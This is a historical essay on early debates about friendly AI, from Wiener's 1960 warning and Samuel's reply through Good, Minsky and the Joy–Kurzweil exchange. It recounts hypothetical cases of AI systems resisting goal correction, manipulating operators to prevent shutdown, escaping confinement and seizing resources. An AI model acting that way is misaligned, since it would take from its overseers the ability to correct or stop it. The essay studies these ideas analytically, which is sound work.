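# Were early concerns about friendly AI taken seriously? The public debate before the deep learning boom

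## What friendly AI meant and what counts as taking it seriously

Friendly artificial intelligence, or friendly AI, is a powerful AI system whose goals reliably benefit humanity. The term also covers the study of how to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, introduced the term around 2000, when he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky and a small circle around the institute expected people to build machines as intelligent as themselves, perhaps quite soon. They thought the builders would have to get the machines' goals right beforehand, because there might be no chance to correct them afterwards.

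Most AI researchers of the time were not trying to build machines with human abilities. They wrote programs that played chess or filtered spam. The deep learning boom, the rapid progress of large neural networks, began only about 2012. The people who did talk about machines with human abilities often talked about long life and abundance, and some of them also worried about the dangers.

### The vocabulary

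The friendly AI debate concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A chess program is not an AGI, however well it plays, but a machine that could learn chess, then bookkeeping, then organic chemistry would be much closer. The idea is older than the term, which Mark Gubrud used in 1997, according to web3.lu (2013). The term spread from a separate, later suggestion. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls looking for a title around 2002 for a book on such machines. Goertzel knew the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" instead.

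In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work would set off an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine would surpass people at that too. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. For example, a program slightly better at programming than the people who wrote it could rewrite itself, and the new version would be better at rewriting. If the whole chain ran in days or hours, too fast for people to correct anything, it would be a hard takeoff. Good called the first machine to far surpass people the last invention they need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) complained that Good had recognized the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

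Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world too much for anyone to forecast what follows. In 1993, a forecaster could extrapolate progress in computer hardware up to that point, but Vinge could offer only analogies for even the month after it, chiefly the rise of humans among the animals. He expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later used the word for a much more hopeful vision, which he dated to 2045.

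Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the mind. The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, himself a transhumanist. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons would be horrible but would not meet this definition, because humanity could eventually recover.

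The Singularity Institute's introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), describes a car factory that gives a self-modifying AI the absolute goal of painting cars green. The factory then decides it wants red cars. The AI predicts that changing its goal would lead it to paint cars red, leaving fewer green ones. By its only standard that is a loss, so it tries to stop the change, without any hatred or ambition.

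The proposed remedy was to make the goal probabilistic. The AI would treat "paint the cars green" as evidence of what its programmers intended, and a later correction as better evidence of the same intention. Similarly, a person who is told the sky is blue will revise that belief when the speaker adds that this is true only by day. The institute thought this architecture would take little effort compared with building an AI at all, but someone would still have to build it deliberately.

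### Asimov's laws and machine ethics

Many people already had an answer to the whole problem from Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which robots obey three laws. A robot must not injure a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Brookings' *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* points out that the laws are a plot device, and that the stories are mostly about robots that follow them and still go wrong.

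The advocates of friendly AI had a deeper reason for rejecting Asimov's laws. Such rules assume that a machine has a nature of its own that must be restrained, but an AI has no nature until somebody builds one. The 2001 article therefore compared adding endless safeguards to charging at full speed at a door that stands ajar. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the founding treatise on the subject, described the task as creating a friendly will, whereas Asimov's laws would control an unfriendly one. On this view, the safeguards will not save anyone if the machine stops wanting to be friendly. The article warned just as firmly against the opposite mistake of typing in some goals and walking away.

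Vinge had a different objection. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that people competing with one another would favour the rivals. The same argument applies to friendly AI if making a machine friendly reduces its performance.

Machine ethics is easier to confuse with friendly AI, because it was an academic field with conferences and working programs. It dealt with the conduct of limited systems. One program from the 2000s, for instance, used ethicists' verdicts to learn when a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment and when to try to change the patient's mind. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), written at the Singularity Institute, listed four assumptions that made such work manageable and explained why each might fail for a machine far more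 intelligent than people.

| What machine ethics could assume | What changes with a superintelligent system |
|---|---|
| People design the agent, and it cannot alter its own architecture | The system could rewrite itself, so it needs goals it would not choose to rewrite |
| People hold more power than the agent and can give it reasons to cooperate | The system could impose its preferences, so it must prefer the same outcomes as people for their own sake |
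| Engineers can test the agent in conditions close to those of its real use | Its knowledge, abilities and incentives change as it grows, and goals that produced good conduct earlier may produce catastrophe |
| Design goes forward in small steps under human supervision | An intelligence explosion could leave the system free to act on whatever goals it then has |

The same paper contrasts machines that follow rules for particular situations with machines that rank outcomes and choose the action with the best expected result. Rules are rigid and work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Shulman and colleagues concluded that a superintelligent system would have to rely mostly on ranking outcomes, with values that fully reflect those of humanity. They added that people poorly understand where their moral intuitions come from, which makes those values hard to write down.

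*Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) reports a decade-long boom in machine ethics, but most of that boom was not attention to friendly AI. The philosopher Colin Allen, a leading figure in machine ethics, distanced himself from the idea. In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), he professed scepticism about the singularity and thought even machines that could follow moral principles were a remote prospect.

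### The field from 1956 to 2012

Artificial intelligence took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organisers thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Results fell far short. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British research council a damning review of the field. British funding shrank, American military funders also cut back, and the field entered its first slump. Funding returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's rules for a job such as diagnosing an infection. They proved brittle and expensive to maintain. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and a second slump lasted into the 1990s.

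After that the field did well by pursuing narrower goals. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in 2005 a driverless car from Stanford finished a 132-mile desert course. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, human-like intelligence proved elusive, while systems for specific tasks made much greater progress but showed intelligence only within their own domains. The turning point came in 2012, when better hardware let researchers scale up neural networks, a technique already decades old (Burden, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, 2023). The computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then roughly every six months for some years afterward.

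People who advocated AGI in the 2000s knew that the field had a record of broken promises. Vinge repeated a fellow writer's remark that enthusiasts had been making the same claim for thirty years. The 2001 article conceded that the scientific consensus was that no existing project had the potential to grow into a true AI. Legg told the journalist Cade Metz that, around 2007, anybody who raised general AI with other researchers would be considered "at best eccentric" (quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI*, 2024).

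People who thought machine intelligence was remote did not necessarily think it impossible. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker, where participants generally agreed that minds can exist without a biological basis. Most of them thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw hardware power. A minority thought computers might fall short of it by as much as a factor of ten billion. The workshop was called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", so it hardly drew a cross-section of the field, but it suggests that the disagreement was about timing.

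### The hopes

Optimistic accounts of the future in the 2000s were fairly consistent. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* lists a radically longer healthy life, the end of disease and unnecessary suffering, stronger minds and bodies, the settlement of space and the possibility of superintelligent machines. Kurzweil's work added the merging of minds with computers. Good had gone further in 1965, writing in a passage extracted on organism.earth that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine.

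The Singularity Institute shared most of this. In July 2004 it launched a website called "3 Laws Unsafe", timed to the release of the film *I, Robot*. In its press release, *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004), the institute called the constraints shown in the film extremely dangerous and promised that enhanced intelligence would help with disease, poverty and hunger more readily than other philanthropic causes. Three years earlier it had said it believed true AI could arrive within ten years, and it wanted to build that AI itself. Yudkowsky's shorthand for a friendly outcome included an end to involuntary pain and death.

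The worried and the merely hopeful disagreed about whether friendliness had to be designed into AI. Allen observed that the techno-optimists awaiting the singularity also believed the machines would be essentially friendly. Yudkowsky expected equally large benefits, but only if someone designed the machines to be friendly.

### Three claims that the debate ran together

People who argued about friendly AI were often arguing about different claims. One is that AI could be dangerous, another is that it probably will be unless someone takes special care, and a third is that safety must be solved before anyone builds AGI.

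Anyone who grants that a superintelligent machine is possible will find it hard to deny that AI could be dangerous. Bostrom gave the example of a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He presented this as a mistake we might make, and assumed that great intelligence would give the machine the power to carry it out.

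The claim that AI would be dangerous by default needs more argument. The green-paint story provides some, since a system with a fixed goal will resist correction unless its designers have arranged otherwise. But the same article denied that AI would turn hostile unprompted, and said the remedy would take fairly little effort. A reader could accept all of that and still expect competent engineers to apply the remedy routinely. Burden separately questions an assumption behind much of the early reasoning, that an advanced AI would always act to maximise some measure of value. Human beings, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously behave that way.

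The demand for safety before AGI rests on two further premises, that a failure could not be repaired afterwards and that useful work can be done in advance. Shulman and colleagues defended the first by arguing that an intelligence explosion might make safety critical so suddenly that research would have to begin before it was clearly needed. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes the corresponding proposal, to give the AI our goals before it improves itself beyond our control, and then argues at length that human values are complex and hard to specify. The 2001 article supported starting early by comparing the problem to the Y2K bug, since four-digit years cost almost nothing to include at the outset but a great deal to add later. It also argued that growing computing power makes AI easier to build without making friendliness any easier.

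A person can accept that AI could be dangerous and still reject the demand that safety come first. Someone who expects slow progress through many intermediate machines will plan to test and repair each one, which is what machine ethics assumed. Someone who thinks AGI is a century off may suspect that safety work done now would fit the wrong design. A person can also favour early safety work while doubting that disaster is likely. Shulman and colleagues argued from expected impact. A 1 percent chance of killing the nearly seven billion people alive in 2009, for example, amounts to almost 70 million expected deaths.

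The British astronomer Martin Rees held a mixed position. Burden reports that in *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees put Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it. Shulman and colleagues cite the same book to support thinking carefully about superintelligence long before anyone can build it.

### Four tests

"Taken seriously" is just as vague, and four questions help define it. Did anyone outside the group that raised the concern report it? Did anyone respond to it with arguments? Did it attract funding or research? Did it change what AI developers did?

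The lowest standard for taking friendly AI seriously is reporting on it. A newspaper article would meet that standard, even a mocking one, but the institute's 2004 press release does not, because the institute was writing about itself.

A reasoned answer has to address some step of the argument. Allen's complaint that believers in the singularity assume intelligence is fundamentally computation does this, because others can examine that premise, while calling somebody eccentric addresses no step at all. By this standard, a reasoned rejection counts as taking the concern seriously, but an endorsement from someone who has not followed the argument does not.

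Funding and research are better documented, but they are hard to interpret. Papers in machine ethics may have nothing to do with AGI. Someone who donated to an institute that presented AI as both a danger and a cure for poverty may have given money in the hope of ending poverty.

Changed practice is the most demanding of the four. It requires a design choice, a delay or a binding rule that a project would not otherwise have adopted, and statements of concern are not enough. In 2001 the institute made one concrete request, that any project with a sufficiently general architecture build in goals open to correction. It knew of only one project advanced enough to begin. Finding no change in practice would therefore be limited evidence that the concerns were not taken seriously, because a laboratory that built chess programs or spam filters had nothing to change.

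## Norbert Wiener's warning of 1960 and Arthur Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in the journal *Science*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might give a machine the wrong purpose and find out too late to stop it. Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Four months later Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program that Wiener used as evidence, rejected the warning in the same journal.

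People feared machines long before Wiener's warning. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the danger, starts with the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 called for every machine to be destroyed. It also quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. Wiener added an explanation of how a machine could do great harm without wanting anything.

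### How Wiener argued

Wiener thought the checkers programs contradicted the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. The simplest game-playing programs gave fixed numerical weights to such things as the number of pieces and their mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviewed earlier games, worked out which weights correlated best with winning, and used those in later play. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat its programmer, who had written every rule but could not foresee its tactics or even its weights.

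Speed made this dangerous, because a machine can finish a job long before anyone understands how it is doing it, and criticism afterwards is useless. An off switch helps only if somebody knows there is a reason to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but send back no information about their position, so the patient cannot stand.

One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity, and it makes bottles that nobody will buy. The unsold stock may bankrupt the business before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have halted the factory at any time in those six months but did not know it was necessary. The instruction also left out the reason for making bottles, which was to sell them.

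Wiener also gave an example with much higher stakes than a bottle maker's bankruptcy, a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring of the games did not match what the country actually wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points.

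Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started must check beforehand that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire". This claim is more modest than the later case for friendly AI. It doesn't require AGI or an intelligence explosion, and the bottle factory doesn't resist correction, unlike the AI in the green-paint story. Wiener also expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time. Friends told him that master-level chess was 10 to 25 years away, but he declined to make his own forecast.

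Wiener also made a looser argument from slavery. Masters want slaves who are intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He argued that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners, and that better machines would bring Butler's catastrophe nearer. This comparison does suggest a machine with wishes of its own, and it was much easier to attack.

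### What Samuel answered

Samuel had described his program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). It lost to him at first and later came to beat him, but this did not persuade him that a machine could have a will. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote in his reply, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that it derives from these by rules the programmer specified. Samuel held that anyone who thought otherwise believed either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

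Samuel's checkers program fits this description well. He wanted it to win and wrote the procedure for adjusting its weights, while the program itself had no reason to prefer winning to losing.

Samuel's reply is a strong answer to the argument from slavery, but it hardly addresses the bottle factory. The machine there has no will either, and everything it does follows from the owner's instruction, as Samuel requires, but the instruction itself is flawed. Samuel's point about subsidiary intentions even supports Wiener's case, since a programmer who supplies a goal and some rules for pursuing it may not know what steps will follow.

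Samuel's remark about genies misses Wiener's point in the same way. Wiener had brought in magic because magic in stories grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death in a factory. To answer Wiener, Samuel would have had to show that people will notice bad instructions in time, perhaps because they test machines first or keep watching them. That would have been a reasonable argument in 1960, but it is about human supervision, and the machine's lack of a will does not settle it.

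Samuel never changed his mind. In draft comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that the fears had turned out largely unjustified. He much preferred the 1952 paper, in which Wiener had said that the danger lay only in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not in an independent will. Samuel wrote that this conclusion was still valid.

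But Wiener's bottle factory could fairly be described as an embodiment of human stupidity. The two men agreed about where the trouble would come from, but only Samuel found this reassuring. The lack of a disaster by 1981 is some evidence against Wiener's urgency, but weaker evidence against his conclusion, which applied only to machines that nobody could interrupt in time.

I. J. Good, who coined the term "intelligence explosion", was already tired of the principle Samuel relied on, that a computer does only what people program it to do. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) recalled hearing it at one symposium after another. He thought the cliché had been useful for explaining computers to beginners but was becoming less convincing now that programs played checkers and proved theorems, sometimes with better proofs than the programmers would have thought of.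 He answered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain by pointing out that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated.

### The optimists and their timetables

Wiener and Samuel wrote at a time when the founders of AI expected rapid success. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics took seriously. Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation.

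Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such forecasts back to their original context and found that later writers often exaggerate them. Simon's prediction that machines would within twenty years be able to do any work a man can do, often dated to 1965, goes back to 1960. In the same passage, he said that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. He was forecasting the division of labour, and it is not clear that he meant AGI.

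Opinion in the field was also more divided than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27 percent expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, raised the question of what to do if machines became smarter than people and started to take over. Judging by the machines of the day and the difficulty of programming anything general, he wrote, "this bridge is a long way in the future", if people ever had to cross it.

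This is a better reason than Samuel's for setting the matter aside, because it allows that there might one day be something to worry about. But people who shared Simon's or Minsky's timetable could not give it. Those who expected thinking machines to arrive soon had the most reason to ask about control, yet Bostrom later judged that early forecasters rarely considered risk, according to a *Superintelligence Reading Group*'s notes on his book. I. J. Good was the clearest exception.

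### Good's condition and his change of mind

In 1959, the year before Wiener's article appeared, IBM published a report on artificial neural networks in which Good predicted an intelligence explosion, after which people would no longer need to work. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Yudkowsky's definition of friendly AI includes much the same requirement.

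Good did not think the danger was a reason to wait. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and he wanted a single machine under United Nations control. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine, and only later adds the condition that it be docile enough to explain how to control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, observes that later writers nearly always leave out both the opening claim and the condition.

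The condition is awkward because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, so they would have to trust its answer before they could control it. Good came back to the problem several times.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. He also explained why people could not count on switching the power off. The machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, then later replace them with robots. It could ridicule its opponents as "Ludditeniks" and eventually have them imprisoned. Good concluded that people should watch the motivation of machines, as they should with politicians. Wiener's operators fail to use the switch because they lack information, whereas Good's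 machine acts to prevent them from using it.

In 1982 Good noted that philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the answers, which again assumes that the machine is already docile.

By 1998 Good had changed his mind about building ultraintelligent machines. In a biographical note for an IEEE Computer Society award, he wrote that "survival" in the opening of his 1965 paper should perhaps read "extinction". He now believed that international competition would make it impossible to prevent a machine takeover, and he called people lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant only after Good died in 2009, so the reversal can have had little influence on the debate at the time.

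### Minsky and the magazine quotation

Minsky may never have given the most famous warning attributed to a founder of AI. Sparrow (2023) opens *Friendly AI will still be our master* with his supposed remark of 1970 that people might never get control back from computers: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow took it from an article by Brad Darrach in *Life* magazine and treats it as genuine. In the same article, Minsky predicts a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years.

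There are good reasons to distrust Darrach. Minsky denied the three-to-eight-year forecast as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and said in an interview published in 1997 that the quotation was "made up". Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained that many direct quotations were imaginary or taken badly out of context. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could travel the moon for months without instructions, but it could barely get down a straight corridor.

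Most of this concerns the forecast, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. It is therefore uncertain whether Minsky also disowned the line about pets, so that line should not serve as evidence of what he thought.

There is better evidence that Minsky took the possibility seriously. *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on the social effects of computers, quotes him as saying that it is unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He left open "whether or not we could retain some sort of control", and whether people would want to. In 1984 he wrote an afterword to Vinge's story *True Names*, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists among works on machines that follow their rules with results nobody intended. In the 1997 interview he said that around 1970 he had thought hard work would produce an intelligent system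 in "four to four hundred years". That range is so wide that the question of control need not have seemed pressing.

### Who listened

Reporters noticed Wiener. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces newspaper clippings, one headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". Another newspaper reported in 1960 that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over. In 1949, the *New York Times* had asked Wiener for an essay on the coming machine age, but the editor turned down two drafts. Wiener wrote in the essay that machines would do what people asked for, which might not be what they should have asked for.

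The warning reached a public that was already arguing about automation. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Optimists expected higher productivity and an end to drudgery, while pessimists expected unemployment. Wiener doubted that machines would bring a life of leisure. In *God and Golem*, in a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2019), he called the future a struggle against the limits of our own intelligence, "not a comfortable hammock". *Fortune* took up an old fear in October 1964 with *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which mentioned Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice in its opening lines.

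The warning also got reasoned answers, but few dealt with mistaken instructions. *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine feature that included an interview with Wiener, quoted a Dr. Fano, who compared a computer to a knife, dangerous only in irresponsible hands. Wiener's factory owner is not irresponsible in that sense, since his request sounds sensible.

There is no sign that a research programme followed Wiener's article, and he had not asked for one. He ended it by urging scientists to imagine where their new powers might lead. Good did ask for an organisation, so his proposal is a fairer test of whether early concerns were taken seriously. *AI Risk & Opportunity* has five entries between Good's proposal and 1993: an essay, a novel, another paper by Good, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec and Vinge's essay. It is a list of ideas and could have missed a small institution, but the first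 body known to have resembled what Good wanted is the Singularity Institute, founded thirty years after his proposal. There is also no record of a developer changing a design because of Wiener, and Samuel, whose program had prompted part of the argument, saw no problem to fix.

Disappointments in AI research then made the question look less urgent. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, and a search for published forecasts from 1971 to 1992 found only three. Two were by Moravec, who acknowledged in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence but still wanted to build them. He argued that a culture that stayed small would sooner or later meet a virus or an asteroid it could not survive.

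Later advocates of AI safety partly had to rediscover Wiener. On LessWrong, a forum that the Singularity Institute created, the post *Norbert Wiener's paper “Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation”* describes a striking overlap between Wiener's article and the forum's discussions of AI risk.

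## Bill Joy's warning of 2000 and Ray Kurzweil's answer

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that some lines of research could wipe out humanity and that scientists should give them up. He traced his alarm to a conversation with Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. Kurzweil replied in articles and public debates, and most fully in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), the main statement of the hopeful view.

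According to Kurzweil, the *New York Times* reported that about ten thousand articles had discussed Joy's warning. But Joy wrote mostly about things that copy themselves and said little about what goals an intelligent machine would have.

### The hopes that alarmed Joy

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a version of Vinge's essay on the singularity, already combined hope with worry. In its best case, people become their own successors and live as long as the universe lasts. Vinge hoped to achieve this through intelligence amplification, which means improving people with computers, networks and direct links to the brain instead of building a separate mind. But he could not show that this would be safer. He wrote that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human.

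Vinge also doubted that anybody could stop or contain the process. He argued that a government that banned the work would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He disagreed with Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of nanotechnology (building machines and materials molecule by molecule), who thought people could confine a superhuman machine and use its results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that the prisoners would surely find a way out over years of their own time.

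Hans Moravec, a founder of a large robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to replace people altogether. In a passage Joy quotes from *Robot*, Moravec says that northern mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the Americas. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. But he thought taxes on the robots' output might support humanity in style, perhaps for a long while.

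When they met, Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which promised that people would merge with robots rather than lose to them, and would become nearly immortal. Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. He was most troubled by a long quotation about people who depend on machines so heavily that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He learned only on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

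Joy then flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, whose knowledge of computing and physics he respected more than anyone else's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Kurzweil had already quoted Hillis as saying he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

### The case for relinquishment

Joy grouped robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, an engineered germ can multiply, and a laboratory accident might be enough to start the process. In the worst case for nanotechnology, known as gray goo, replicating machines would reduce the living world to dust within days.

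Joy also worried that a small group or even one person could cause such a disaster, because the new technologies would require mainly knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. Companies were already developing these technologies for profit. Until 1999 Joy had expected progress in computer chips to run into physical limits around 2010. News about electronics built from single molecules persuaded him that the computers of 2030 would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed to him enough for an intelligent robot.

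Joy considered two other responses. People could flee into space, but they would leave most of humanity behind. They could build defences, such as the immune system of protective nanomachines that Drexler had proposed, but those machines might attack the living world. That left relinquishment, which meant limiting dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to abandon the development of biological weapons without preconditions, which was followed by international conventions against biological and chemical weapons in 1972 and 1993. He wanted a comparable system of inspection for the new technologies, and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and report it when they saw it. He admitted that inspection would be much harder for these technologies because they do not divide neatly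 into military and commercial uses. The difficulty seems worst for AI because, while an inspector can look for a forbidden germ, the same computer could handle airline bookings or run research on intelligent machines.

Joy relied on other people's estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Even Kurzweil, an optimist, gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through".

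### Joy on the goals of machines

Joy mentioned Moravec's suggestion that people pass laws requiring robots to be "nice", and he put Asimov's three laws in a footnote, but he did not ask whether either would work. He thought it was a small step from one intelligent robot to a species that makes evolved copies of itself. He did not discuss whether the builders of that first robot could choose its goals.

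Joy had spent twenty years trying to make computers as reliable as he wanted, and they were still far from it. "My personal experience suggests we tend to overestimate our design abilities," he wrote. This is a good objection to friendly AI, which requires programmers to get something right when a mistake could be disastrous. The objection does not depend on self-replication, but Joy used it only to support caution in general.

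The difference between germs and AI matters for policy. The only safe course with a germ that could spread out of control may be never to make it, because it has no goals to correct. An AI has whatever goals its builders manage to give it, so they could instead try to give it safe ones.

Drawing on the same public debate, the Singularity Institute argued in *What is Friendly AI?* that its own field, friendly AI, was the best of the disputed technologies to develop first, because only AI could "in theory, be given a conscience". It said that success would then help people develop nanotechnology safely. Joy, by contrast, wanted scientists to stop. Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, published the institute's article on 3 May 2001, a few weeks after posting one of his replies to Joy, so anyone following the argument there could also have read about friendly AI.

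### The replies to Joy

John Seely Brown, the director of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, and Paul Duguid, who studied technology and society at the University of California, Berkeley, replied within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of tunnel vision. They recalled that in the 1950s, enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home while pessimists had predicted an apocalypse. Both groups had focused on the technology and overlooked the people around it. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl greatly slowed the growth of nuclear power. Genetically modified food faced a similar slowdown in 2000, as consumers boycotted it and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

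Brown and Duguid thought worries about robots were premature because robots could not learn in any significant way and computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. They complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

This was a fair description of the robots of 2000, but Joy's date for an intelligent robot was 2030, so he could accept it and still worry. The nuclear example is awkward for a different reason. The neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl became a political force because of accidents that left most people alive to object, whereas Joy and the advocates of friendly AI feared a first accident that nobody could recover from. Brown and Duguid's example of the Y2K bug was better, because people dealt with the bug before it could do its damage. But that example supports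 starting work on safety early, and the Singularity Institute used it to argue for doing so.

Brown and Duguid were not hostile to Joy, and compared him with Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells, whose warnings had helped prevent the futures they predicted. In a second reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), they agreed that self-replication was a profound challenge, but thought that tunnel vision made the threats seem too large and the solutions insignificant.

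Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that no one could pick out which technologies to relinquish. According to the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars had been good or bad for society on balance. People cannot settle that question even with hindsight, yet Joy wanted them to judge inventions in advance. Dertouzos added that faster chips will not necessarily be smarter. Joy's argument does have a gap here, because he said very little about the software needed to turn the computing power of 2030 into an intelligent robot.

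The harshest reply came from the extropians, a strongly optimistic circle of transhumanists. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the extropian philosopher Max More accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier thinking on future technologies and called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. Kurzweil argued in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

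### What came of the proposal

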